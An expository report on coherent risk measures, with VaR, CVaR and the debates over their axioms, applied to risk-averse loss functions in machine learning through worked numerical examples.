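# Coherent risk measures as a basis for risk-averse loss functions in statistical learning

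## Prediction losses, averages and tails

A coherent risk measure summarizes an uncertain loss as a single number and satisfies four consistency conditions: monotonicity, translation equivariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath published these conditions between 1997 and 1999, with banks and their regulators in mind. A closely related problem arises in statistical learning, the study of how a computer can fit a prediction rule to examples. Any prediction rule makes errors of many sizes, and someone must choose how to combine them into one number for the computer to minimize. The usual choice is the average. The average is a coherent risk measure, but other coherent risk measures put extra weight on large errors, and a training objective built on one of these is a risk-averse loss function.

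### Scores and losses

A classifier assigns each case to a class. With two classes, such as patients with and without a disease, the true label $y$ can be written as $+1$ or $-1$. Most classifiers compute a score $f(x)$ from the case's measured features $x$ and use the sign of the score as the predicted label. *Risk-Averse Classification* (Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong, 2018) uses a linear classifier as its running example. Its score is $v^\top x - \gamma$, a weighted sum of the features minus a threshold. The cases with score zero form a plane, and if the weight vector $v$ has length one, the size of the score is the distance from that plane. The product $y f(x)$ is therefore positive when the predicted label is right and negative when it is wrong, and it is farther from zero the farther the case is from the plane.

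A loss function turns this product into a penalty. Three of them matter most for classification, and all three appear in the catalogue of 43 losses that Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues (2023), in *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning*, compiled:

$$\ell_{0/1} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y f(x) < 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \ell_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\, 1 - y f(x)) \qquad \ell_{\log} = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right)$$

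| $y f(x)$ | Zero-one | Hinge | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right, by a wide margin) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (right, narrowly) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 (wrong, narrowly) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| −3 (wrong, by a wide margin) | 1 | 4 | 3.05 |

The zero-one loss only counts mistakes, so a near miss adds as much loss as a gross error. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, grows as a case moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, and it is also positive for correctly labelled cases close to the boundary. If the classifier converts its score into a probability by the formula $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. A loss of 3 means that the classifier gave the true label a probability of about 5 per cent.

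People usually care about the zero-one loss but train on one of the others. Training adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, but a small adjustment usually changes no predicted label, so the zero-one loss stays flat and gives no direction to follow. Hinge and log loss are surrogates, convex replacements that do have a slope. As Ciampiconi and colleagues explain, a good surrogate is Fisher consistent, which means that minimising its expected value over the true population also minimises the expected zero-one loss. Both the condition and the conclusion of this guarantee concern expected losses.

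### The average as a choice

Each of these formulas scores a single case. Over a population, a classifier produces a distribution of losses, so comparing two classifiers means comparing two distributions. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) treats the way the distribution is summarized as a design decision, separate from the choice of loss function. A designer could build a criterion on the distribution's expected value, median or variance.

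The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), settles the matter in favour of the average. Given $n$ training cases and a set of candidate classifiers, it works out for each candidate $h$ the average

$$\bar\ell(h) = \frac{\ell_1(h) + \ell_2(h) + \dots + \ell_n(h)}{n},$$

where $\ell_i(h)$ is the loss of $h$ on the $i$-th case, and picks the candidate with the lowest average. The justification rests on an assumption, namely that the training cases are independent draws from the population the classifier will later meet. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, as Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, recall, the expected loss of the ERM solution approaches the lowest that any candidate can achieve as $n$ grows. (The word "risk" in the name is a trap. It means expected loss, a usage that goes back to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory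 of 1939. A risk measure, in the sense used from here on, is any rule for summing up the losses.)

Holland and Tanabe trace the default use of the average partly to early learning theory, which dealt with the zero-one loss. Because this loss can only be 0 or 1, its mean determines its whole distribution, so two classifiers that err on 8 per cent of cases have the same loss distribution. Vladimir Vapnik's later formulation of learning kept the expected value but allowed any loss. With a hinge or log loss, two models can have the same average loss but different loss distributions.

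Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same ten cases. Classifier A has losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0, while classifier B has a loss of 0.55 on every case. A's mean loss is 0.5 and B's is 0.55, so ERM selects A. But the average of the worst two losses is 2.1 for A and 0.55 for B, so ranking the classifiers by their worst fifth selects B. If these are hinge losses, A misclassifies two of the ten cases and B misclassifies none, so ERM on the surrogate selects the classifier with more mistakes. This is consistent with Fisher consistency, which applies to the best possible score function and not to every pair of candidates.

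An older remedy keeps the average but transforms each loss first. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of this for gambles in the eighteenth century, replacing each payout by its logarithm before averaging, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later derived expected utility from axioms of rational preference. Squaring every loss in the ten cases gives averages of 1.07 for A and 0.30 for B, so B can be preferred without replacing the average by a new summary. A case's squared loss depends only on that case, whereas its contribution to the average of the worst two also depends on the other losses. A's loss of 1.2 is included in that average, but it would not be if two other cases had losses of 3.0.

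### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The average of the worst two out of ten is an instance of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the coherent risk measure that learning researchers use most. Its definition goes through a simpler quantity, value-at-risk (VaR). For a random loss $L$ and a tail fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{t : P(L \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

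VaR is the lowest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. CVaR averages these thresholds over the whole tail, which equals the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, express the contrast as two questions a bank might ask about its worst cases: what is the least it loses, and what does it lose on average?

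| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | VaR of A | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cases) | – | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.00 | 0.55 |

At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR is the mean loss, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the maximum loss. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore moves the objective from ERM towards pure worst-case analysis. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) criticises worst-case analysis for considering only the most extreme outcomes, however unlikely, and ignoring ordinary performance. In this example, a small reduction in $\alpha$ from 1 is enough to favour B, which has the lower CVaR at every $\alpha$ below about 0.91 because its mean is only a tenth worse than A's and its losses have no spread.

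At $\alpha = 0.2$, VaR is 0.4 for A and 0.55 for B, so A looks safer, although its CVaR at the same level is nearly four times B's. (Any threshold from 0.4 to just under 1.2 leaves exactly two of A's losses above it, and VaR is defined as the lowest. At $\alpha = 0.25$ no such choice arises, A's VaR is still 0.4, and the ranking is the same.) If A's worst loss were 300 instead of 3, its VaR at 0.2 would still be 0.4, but its CVaR would be 150.6. Rockafellar makes this objection to quantile rules in general, because a limit on how often things go wrong does not distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster. VaR also fails one of the four axioms, subadditivity.

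In a finite sample, the average over the "worst fraction" of cases can depend on how that fraction is defined. Many authors describe CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) starts from that description before giving a more general formula. The two agree when the loss has a continuous distribution, but not on classifier A, where three losses are at least 0.4 and their average is 1.53, not 2.1. The worst fraction also isn't always a whole number of cases. At $\alpha = 0.15$, it is one and a half cases out of ten. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) rounds up, which gives 2.1; Acerbi and Tasche round down, which gives 3.0; the integral gives 2.4. The difference is negligible with thousands of cases in the tail, but it can matter when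 $\alpha$ and the sample are small.

### Signs, levels and names

From here on, a larger loss is worse and $\alpha$ is the share of worst cases, so $\alpha = 0.05$ means the worst 5 per cent. Much of the literature uses different conventions, but Vitt and colleagues use this one, as do Löhr and colleagues, who write $\tau$ instead of $\alpha$.

The level is the more common source of confusion. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), the manuscript behind most later work on training with CVaR, indexes CVaR by a confidence level $\beta$, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and uses $\alpha$ for the loss threshold. Laguel and colleagues write the confidence level as $p$. The notation still varies. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) uses a tail fraction $\tau$ and notes that the same quantity is CVaR at level $1-\tau$ in the other notation. The convention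 is usually clear when the level is 0.95 or 0.05, but it may not be when the level is 0.8. On classifier A, CVaR at level 0.8 is 2.1 if 0.8 is a confidence level (the worst 20 per cent) and 0.625 if it is a tail fraction (the worst 80 per cent).

Sign conventions differ mainly between finance and learning. Acerbi and Tasche let $X$ stand for a portfolio's profit, so the worst cases are the lowest values and minus signs appear throughout the formulas. Adding a sure amount to $X$ then lowers the risk by that amount, whereas it raises the risk by the same amount when $X$ is a loss.

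Other names for CVaR include expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, superquantile, tail VaR and mean shortfall. When $\alpha n$ is a whole number $k$, the sample CVaR is the "average top-$k$ loss" of the machine-learning literature.

### When the average is the wrong summary

There is a good case for using the average wherever losses add up. Suppose a firm sorts 100,000 letters with classifier A or B, and each unit of loss costs it one cent. A costs about 500 dollars and B about 550. The firm pays the total, which is the mean loss times the number of letters. With so many small and largely independent losses, the total will be close to its expected value. It makes no difference to the firm which letters caused which losses, so B would cost ten per cent more for no benefit. Rockafellar similarly argues that expectations suit long-range operation, where the ups and downs can safely cancel.

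They are poorly suited to judging the strength of a bridge, as he also points out, since nobody would accept a structure that is safe only on average. Similarly, if the ten cases are ten patients, the first patient's loss of zero does nothing for the tenth, whose loss is 3.0. Löhr and colleagues open with a treatment policy that works well in expectation but may still leave an individual with a catastrophic outcome. With rare events, errors that appear similar in a classifier's output can also differ enormously in the damage they cause. Vitt and colleagues give the example of a missed hurricane, where the damage is a steeply non-linear function of the features the forecaster used.

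A low average error can hide poor performance on a small class, even when no single error is catastrophic. If ten of 1,000 people are ill, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an error rate of only 1 per cent but misses every ill person. Holland and Tanabe list this kind of imbalance among the known failures of average-case training, along with poor performance for under-represented groups, which can occur even when the data don't record group membership.

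The average loss also depends on the mix of cases in the sample, which may differ from the mix after deployment. Suppose A's two bad cases come from a group that makes up 20 per cent of the training data, and that losses within each group stay the same after deployment. A's mean loss is 2.1 on this group and 0.1 on everybody else. ERM ranks A above B, which is correct for the sample, but the two have equal expected loss if the group's share rises to 22.5 per cent, and B is better above that. At 50 per cent, A's expected loss is 1.1, twice B's.

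Reducing the largest errors can increase the average error. Laguel and colleagues built a toy regression problem in which 80 per cent of the points follow one quadratic curve and 20 per cent follow a very different one. They fitted a single curve to all the points, first by ordinary least squares and then by minimising the CVaR of the squared error at $\alpha = 0.1$. The CVaR fit cut the 95th percentile of the absolute errors from 24.00 to 17.83, and the 90th from 17.29 to 15.93. However, the mean error rose from 7.23 to 10.62, and the 80th percentile from 9.73 to 13.94. The fit became much less accurate for the majority, even on data constructed so that the minority was genuine and worth fitting. Laguel and colleagues assume that outliers have already been removed. Otherwise, a mislabelled case can also be among the worst 10 per cent, and CVaR gives it the same extra weight as a genuine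 one.

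## The four axioms of coherence, 1996–1999

The axioms of coherence grew out of rules for margin deposits and bank capital. A futures trader must pay the exchange a margin, a cash deposit that the exchange keeps if the position loses money and the trader cannot cover the loss. Bank supervisors similarly require a bank to hold a minimum of its owners' capital, so that the owners bear losses before the depositors do. Exchanges and supervisors both need a rule that turns an uncertain position into an amount of money. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets common standards for national bank supervisors, let banks calculate the capital for their trading positions with their own value-at-risk (VaR) models, and VaR became the industry's standard rule.

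In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues compared such quantile rules with the margin rules of American securities regulators and with SPAN, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's margin system. SPAN revalues a position under sixteen scenarios for prices and volatility and takes the largest loss, counting only 35 per cent of the loss in the two most extreme scenarios. They listed the properties any sensible rule should satisfy and checked the existing rules against the list. VaR fails this check, while rules of the SPAN type pass because taking the worst result over a set of scenarios always gives a coherent measure.

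### Risk as missing cash

Let $X$ be the value of a position at some future date, discounted to today's money. A supervisor looks at the possible values of $X$ and either accepts the position or rejects it. The positions that the supervisor accepts form the acceptance set $\mathcal{A}$. The holder of a rejected position can change it, or can add cash until the supervisor is satisfied. The risk of the position is the smallest amount of cash that is enough:

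$$\rho(X) = \inf\{m : X + m \in \mathcal{A}\}.$$

Suppose a position will be worth either 50 or −30. If the supervisor accepts only positions that cannot end below zero, the risk is 30. Now suppose that the bad outcome has a probability of 4 per cent and that the supervisor tolerates a 5 per cent chance of ending below zero, which is the VaR criterion. The supervisor would then accept the position even if the holder took out 50, leaving it worth 0 or −80, so the risk is −50.

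Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that the acceptance set can also be recovered from $\rho$, as the positions with $\rho(X) \le 0$, up to a technical condition on its boundary. An axiom about $\rho$ is therefore also a statement about which positions a supervisor should accept, and it's often easier to judge in that form.

### The axioms

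| Axiom | For the value $X$ of a position | For a loss $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if $X \le Y$ in every outcome, $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$ | if $L \le M$ in every case, $\rho(L) \le \rho(M)$ |
| Translation | $\rho(X + m) = \rho(X) - m$ | $\rho(L + m) = \rho(L) + m$ |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda\rho(X)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$ | $\rho(\lambda L) = \lambda\rho(L)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$ |
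| Subadditivity | $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ | $\rho(L + M) \le \rho(L) + \rho(M)$ |

The middle column follows the 1999 paper, apart from the discounting. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) states the axioms directly for losses, as in the right-hand column. (The finance literature usually calls the second axiom translation invariance. "Equivariance" is the better word, because the number moves along with the shift.)

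**Monotonicity** means that if one position is worth at least as much as another in every outcome, it cannot need more cash to become acceptable. For classifiers, a model whose loss is no larger than another's on every case must not get a worse score.

Monotonicity requires that if one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no larger either. The mean plus one standard deviation is a natural way to penalise risk, and for a normally distributed loss it equals the VaR at a tail fraction of about 16 per cent, but it violates this axiom. Suppose one loss is always 1, and another is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The sure loss has no spread, so it scores 1. The other has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3, so it scores 1.2, although it is never larger than the sure loss.

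In training, this would do real damage. Write $\bar\ell$ for the average loss on $n$ cases and $s$ for the standard deviation. If the loss $\ell_i$ on one case rises slightly, the mean plus one standard deviation changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s}\right),$$

which is negative for any case whose loss lies more than one standard deviation below the average. With nine losses of 1 and one loss of 0, the bracket equals $1 - 3 = -2$ for the case with loss 0. A computer that minimised this objective could improve its score by spoiling the only good prediction, and the score would keep falling until all ten losses were equal to 1.

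The standard deviation penalizes unusually good results as well as bad ones. The mean-upper-semideviation penalizes only the excess above the mean, and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) lists it among the widely used coherent measures. With the full weight of one on the excess, the uncertain loss has a risk of $0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.99$, just below the sure loss's risk of 1.

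**Translation equivariance** means that adding a sure amount of cash to a position reduces the further cash needed by exactly that amount. This follows directly from the definition of $\rho$ through an acceptance set, and it means that risk is measured in units of money.

Some software omits the constant term $\tfrac12\log(2\pi)$, about 0.92, from the log loss of a model that predicts a normal distribution. If the risk measure satisfies the axiom, the omission changes every model's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The average of the squared losses violates the axiom, and adding a constant can reverse its ranking. For the ten-case classifiers A and B, the averages were 1.07 and 0.30, so B ranked first. Adding 10 to every loss before squaring raises the averages to 111.07 and 111.30, so A ranks first, though neither classifier has changed.

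**Positive homogeneity** requires that doubling a position doubles its risk. Artzner and colleagues start from subadditivity, which already implies that $n$ copies of a position carry at most $n$ times the risk of one. Copies of the same position cannot offset each other, so there is no reason to set their risk any lower than that. They were also considering a government that cannot stop many firms from all taking the same position. For prediction errors, the axiom means that changing the unit, such as from dollars to cents, rescales the risk by the same factor.

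**Subadditivity.** The 1999 paper justifies subadditivity on the grounds that a merger does not create extra risk. It argues that under a rule without this property, a trader who wants the position $X + Y$ could open two accounts, one for each part, and pay less margin for the same total. A firm could likewise lower its capital requirement by splitting into two affiliates. Subadditivity also lets a supervisor with 10 units of cash give two trading desks limits of 6 and 4 and know that their joint risk stays within 10, without studying how the desks' positions interact.

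VaR violates the axiom in a simple case. Suppose two loans default independently, each with probability 0.04, and each default costs 100. The chance that neither defaults is $0.96^2 = 0.9216$.

| At $\alpha = 0.05$ | One loan | Sum of the two separate figures | Both loans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

Each loan alone loses money less than 5 per cent of the time, so its VaR is zero. Together they lose money 7.84 per cent of the time, so their VaR is 100. For one loan, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes consist of the 4 per cent in which it defaults and another 1 per cent without loss, which gives a CVaR of 80. For the pair, the worst 5 per cent consist of the 0.16 per cent in which both default and 4.84 per cent in which only one does, so the CVaR is $(0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100)/0.05 = 103.2$.

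Föllmer and Weber's general recipe for showing that VaR can violate subadditivity uses two bad events that are each rare enough to pass the VaR limit but whose union is not. The events need not be independent. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* works through an example with two investments and three scenarios, in which the separate CVaRs add up to 1,600 while the combined position has a CVaR of 1,000.

VaR is subadditive at tail fractions up to one half if all positions are jointly normal, in which case it equals the mean loss plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The result extends to elliptical distributions, a wider family with the same kind of symmetry. Classification losses fit this family poorly. Hinge and log losses cannot be negative, and a good classifier has many losses near zero and a few large ones, so their distribution is much closer to that of the two loans than to a normal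 distribution.

Losses are added together in learning when a model performs several tasks on the same example. An object detector's total loss, for example, is the sum of one loss for identifying the object in a photograph and another for locating it. If the risk measure is subadditive, limits on the risk of each part also limit the risk of the total. VaR does not guarantee this. Both parts can have a VaR of zero, because each goes badly wrong on only 4 per cent of photographs, while the total has a VaR of 100.

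### Convexity in place of two axioms

Subadditivity and homogeneity together give a property that matters more than either for optimisation. Blend two losses in the proportions $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\rho(\lambda L + (1-\lambda)M) \;\le\; \rho(\lambda L) + \rho((1-\lambda)M) \;=\; \lambda\rho(L) + (1-\lambda)\rho(M).$$

The inequality follows from subadditivity and the equality from homogeneity. Together they imply convexity. Föllmer and Schied, in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, describe convexity with an investor who can put everything into one strategy or divide the money between two. The risk of dividing the money is at most the weighted average of the two strategies' risks.

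Conversely, convexity and homogeneity imply subadditivity, since $\rho(L + M) = 2\rho(\tfrac12 L + \tfrac12 M) \le \rho(L) + \rho(M)$. Föllmer and Weber note that any two of convexity, homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third, assuming monotonicity, translation equivariance and zero risk for a position that is always worth zero. So a paper that replaces the 1999 paper's subadditivity axiom with convexity defines the same class of measures, as long as it keeps homogeneity.

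Some papers do not require coherent risk measures to be homogeneous. Rockafellar's 2007 article starts from convexity, monotonicity and the requirement that a constant loss $c$ has risk $c$, and uses the term "coherent in the extended sense" for measures that need not be homogeneous. In this report, coherent measures are always homogeneous.

A more basic reason to begin with convexity is that it follows from translation equivariance and a weaker condition, quasi-convexity, which requires only that a blend of two losses never be riskier than the riskier of the two. This seems about the least one could require of a risk measure that favors diversification. Subtracting from each loss its own risk gives two shifted losses with risk zero. By quasi-convexity, their blend has risk at most zero. Adding the subtracted constants back in the same proportions gives the convexity inequality.

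### Liquidity and the convex measures

The first major objection was to homogeneity, which means that a position in the acceptance set stays there even when the holder multiplies it by a million. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, pointed out that a large position can be riskier than its size suggests, because the holder may not be able to sell it at the market price. Selling 1,000 shares of a small company might lower the price enough to cost the seller 1,000 dollars, and selling 2,000 shares might cost 4,000.

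Föllmer and Schied therefore dropped homogeneity and subadditivity and kept convexity, monotonicity and translation equivariance. They called the result a convex measure of risk. Two other proposals of the same idea appeared independently at about that time, one by Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin and the other by David Heath, one of the four authors of the original axioms. Every coherent measure is convex, but the reverse is false. The standard example for losses is the entropic risk measure

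$$\rho(L) = \log E\left[e^{L}\right].$$

Entropic risk, the logarithm of the expected exponential of the loss, satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but not the other two axioms. If a loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its entropic risk is 0.62. Doubling the loss raises the risk to 1.43, more than twice as much, which violates positive homogeneity. Since the doubled loss is the sum of two identical losses, this also violates subadditivity.

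Artzner and colleagues had foreseen the objection and replied that illiquidity belongs in the calculation of the position's future value. If selling 2,000 shares depresses the price further than selling 1,000, then the value of the larger holding is a random variable lower than $2X$, and homogeneity does not restrict how the two compare. In *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*, Scandolo and Acerbi restate the complaint that doubling a portfolio should often more than double its risk, but question whether convex measures have remedied it. They later developed the approach of adjusting the portfolio's value and leaving the axioms alone. This seems the cleaner solution when the cause is a known effect on prices, but it does not remove the case for convex measures, which also arise for other reasons. If a supervisor accepts positions by their expected utility, with a strictly concave utility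 function, the resulting measure is convex but not coherent, however liquid the market.

### Can a merger add risk?

The dispute over subadditivity has lasted longer. In *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006) accept that merging two insurers has a benefit and ask how far a supervisor may lower the capital requirement because of it. They want to control the shortfall, the part of a loss that exceeds the capital and so falls on the policyholders.

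Suppose two insurers each hold 10 units of capital, and one loses 15 while the other loses 5. As separate firms, they leave a shortfall of 5. A merged firm with 20 units leaves none, because the spare capital of one business covers the excess loss of the other. If the merged firm keeps all 20 units, its shortfall can never exceed the sum of the separate shortfalls. But a subadditive rule may let it hold less, say 18. If both businesses then lose 15, the shortfall is 12, compared with 10 for the separate firms.

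Dhaene and colleagues show that this can happen on average, too, with CVaR as the capital rule. Their example has two losses, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the worst 10 per cent of outcomes the two losses are identical, and otherwise they are independent. At $\alpha = 0.15$ each firm must hold 0.925, which makes 1.85 in total, and the merged firm must hold only 1.8. The expected shortfall rises from about 0.0056 for the two firms together to 0.01 after the merger. (The phrase has its literal meaning here, the average uncovered loss, and is not another name for CVaR.)

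The example works because the worst 15 per cent of outcomes for the merged firm include some in which the two losses partly offset each other, so the firm gets a discount under CVaR, but in the worst 10 per cent, where the capital is most needed, the losses do not offset each other at all. At $\alpha = 0.10$ the discount disappears. Each firm holds 0.95, the merged firm holds 1.9, and the expected shortfall is 0.0025 with or without the merger. Wang and Zitikis (2020) turn this behaviour into an axiom called "no reward for concentration", under which, for a fixed size of tail, two positions that share their worst outcomes get no discount for being combined. CVaR is the only risk measure that satisfies this axiom together with monotonicity, law invariance (only the distribution of the loss matters) and a continuity condition called prudence. Subadditivity is not one of their axioms, although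 CVaR satisfies it.

The tension cannot be removed entirely. Dhaene and colleagues prove that if a subadditive rule never lets a merger raise the shortfall in any outcome, it can grant a discount only to pairs of firms that never exceed their capital at the same time. As a compromise, they judge a merger by the expected shortfall plus a charge $\varepsilon$ for each unit of capital, since capital is expensive to hold. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the merger lowers this total from 0.283 to 0.280, so it is acceptable after all. Every subadditive rule that requires at least the VaR at $\alpha = \varepsilon$ passes this test, including CVaR at that level.

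A merger can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the losses. Suppose banks A and B each have 10 units of capital, and A loses 25 while B loses nothing. If they are separate, A fails with a shortfall of 15 and B pays all its creditors. If they have merged, their combined capital of 20 cannot cover the loss, the whole group fails, and B's creditors share in the shortfall of 5. Creditors lose less in total, but some of the loss now falls on B's creditors, who would otherwise have been safe. If those creditors are banks, they may fail too. Dhaene and colleagues mention this danger of contagion as a reason to doubt subadditivity for capital rules. Shareholders also have a reason to prefer separate firms, because the ruin of one then leaves the other's capital untouched.

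Defenders of the axiom can answer that it only compares the risk of a sum of two payoffs, $\rho(X + Y)$, with $\rho(X) + \rho(Y)$, whereas these examples depend on who is legally liable for what. This is mathematically correct but less helpful to a supervisor, who has to make decisions about legal entities. The original argument for the axiom also concerned legal entities, because it was about a merger.

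Dhaene and colleagues also object to the name, because "coherent" suggests that any other measure must be inadequate. In their view, a set of axioms expresses a belief about what matters in a particular setting. Delbaen, who helped to found the theory, grants in *Risk Measures or Measures that Describe Risk* that it has shortcomings, but he prefers it to "unfounded number juggling".

### When the positions are prediction errors

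The original interpretation of $\rho$ as the cash needed to make a position acceptable does not carry over to learning, because no deposit can make a wrong diagnosis acceptable. Papers on classification tend to adopt the axioms without a new argument. For example, *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* introduces them as an accepted set. Robotics researchers have discussed the axioms more explicitly. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) complain that the field had paid little attention to what makes a risk measure good, and they argue for a set of axioms for the costs that a robot may incur. Their argument concerns what a rational assessment of risk requires and does not involve capital.

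Monotonicity needs no new defence. It never depended on money, and an objective without it can reward a computer for making predictions worse.

The liquidity objection to positive homogeneity mostly disappears in statistical learning, because a hinge loss of 4 is twice a hinge loss of 2 and there is no market to move. An error twice as large may still do far more than twice the damage, as with the missed hurricane. The 1999 reply also works here, since the loss function can include that damage while the risk measure stays homogeneous.

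Without homogeneity, the choice of unit can also decide which model ranks first. Suppose one classifier has a log loss of 0.65 on every case, and another has a loss of practically 0 on half of the cases and 1 on the other half. The entropic measure gives 0.65 to the first and 0.62 to the second, so the second ranks first. Using logarithms to base 2 multiplies each log loss by 1.44. The scores then become 0.94 and 0.96, and the ranking reverses. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) writes the entropic measure with an adjustable parameter $\beta$, as $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log E[e^{\beta L}]$ in terms of losses, and changing the unit amounts to changing $\beta$. This is not a problem for someone who tunes $\beta$ for a fixed unit. Homogeneity is therefore more a convenience for learning than a requirement of rationality, and the same is true of translation equivariance.

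The merger argument needs more care, because "combining" can mean two things for data. One can add or average two losses on the same case, or pool two data sets, which mixes their distributions. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) shows that the two operations can have opposite effects. Averaging two random losses tends to reduce variability, but choosing at random which of two distributions to draw from increases it. Subadditivity and convexity, as the axioms define them, concern only adding or averaging losses.

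The CVaR of pooled data is never below the weighted average of the separate CVaRs. For example, if every patient in one hospital has a loss of 1 and every patient in another has a loss of 3, the CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.5$ are 1 and 3. If we pool equal numbers of patients, the worst half all come from the second hospital, so the pooled CVaR is 3, above the average of 2. Defending subadditivity in learning by saying that "more data diversifies" therefore confuses adding losses, which subadditivity is about, with pooling data.

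Blended models provide the better defence. Suppose two classifiers each have a hinge loss of 100 on 4 per cent of cases and 0 on the rest, and that they fail on different cases. Where one fails, its score is 99 on the wrong side and the other's is 1 on the right side. Their average score is 49 on the wrong side, which gives a hinge loss of 50. The blend therefore has a loss of 50 on 8 per cent of cases.

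| At $\alpha = 0.05$ | Either classifier | The blend |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| VaR | 0 | 50 |
| CVaR | 80 | 50 |

The blend is a clear improvement when measured by CVaR but far worse when measured by VaR. If the loss function is convex and the risk measure is monotone and convex, a blend's risk is never higher than the weighted average of its components' risks. The same property makes the training problem convex. This argument does not depend on mergers of firms, and the objection about capital shortfalls does not apply because a learning algorithm sets no capital aside. The cost function of Dhaene and colleagues in fact supports CVaR here. VaR is the amount of capital that minimises the cost for a given position, but the minimum cost itself is $\varepsilon$ times the CVaR at $\alpha = \varepsilon$. A supervisor who chooses the capital for a given position therefore arrives at VaR.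 A learning algorithm compares classifiers, which is like comparing positions by their minimum cost, and this leads to CVaR.

Two of the objections from banking still apply in a different form. A diversified bank can be more likely than a concentrated one to suffer some loss, as in the example of the two loans, and the blend similarly makes errors on twice as many cases as either classifier. Whether the blend is better depends on how much harm an error of 50 does. If any error above 40 is fatal, the blend doubles the number of deaths. The remedy is again to change the loss, setting it to 1 for an error above 40 and 0 otherwise. CVaR is then 0.8 for either classifier and 1 for the blend, which correctly ranks the blend as riskier. But this loss is not a convex function of the score, so a convex risk measure no longer guarantees that blending is safe or that training is easy.

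The complaint of bank B's creditors also still applies. Compared with the first classifier alone, the blend halves the error for the 4 per cent of cases on which that classifier failed, but it imposes an error of 50 on another 4 per cent who previously had none. CVaR still falls from 80 to 50 because it depends only on the distribution of losses, and none of the four axioms concerns who bears them.

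## Coherence as worst-case reweighting, 1999–2002

Rules of the SPAN type are coherent because they take the worst result over a set of scenarios. Artzner and colleagues also proved the converse in their 1999 paper: every coherent risk measure is a worst case over some set of scenarios, as long as a scenario may be a whole probability distribution. For a training set of $n$ cases, a scenario is a list of weights on the cases, and the theorem takes the form

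$$\rho(L) = \max_{q \in Q}\; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i .$$

Here $L = (\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n)$ lists the losses on the cases, each $q$ is a list of non-negative weights that sum to one, and $Q$ is a closed convex set of such lists. The formula is the dual representation of $\rho$. It can be pictured as a game against an opponent who sees the losses and picks the weights from $Q$ that give the highest weighted average loss. For the mean, $Q$ contains only the list of equal weights, so the opponent has no choice.

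### How the axioms produce the weights

Subadditivity and homogeneity make $\rho$ a convex function of the list of losses, so for any list $L^*$ some affine function $a + \sum q_i \ell_i$ equals $\rho$ at $L^*$ and never exceeds it elsewhere. Homogeneity also forces $a = 0$, because $\rho$ is linear along the ray $\lambda L^*$ and zero at the origin, and an affine function that meets it at $\lambda = 1$ without ever exceeding it must coincide with it along the whole ray. So $\rho$ is, at each point, the maximum of the linear functions that never exceed it, although at this stage the $q_i$ could still be negative.

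Monotonicity rules out negative weights. When the loss is zero on every case, the risk is zero, and lowering the loss on case $i$ to $-1$ cannot raise it. The linear function equals $-q_i$ at this new point and never exceeds $\rho$, so $-q_i \le 0$ and hence $q_i \ge 0$.

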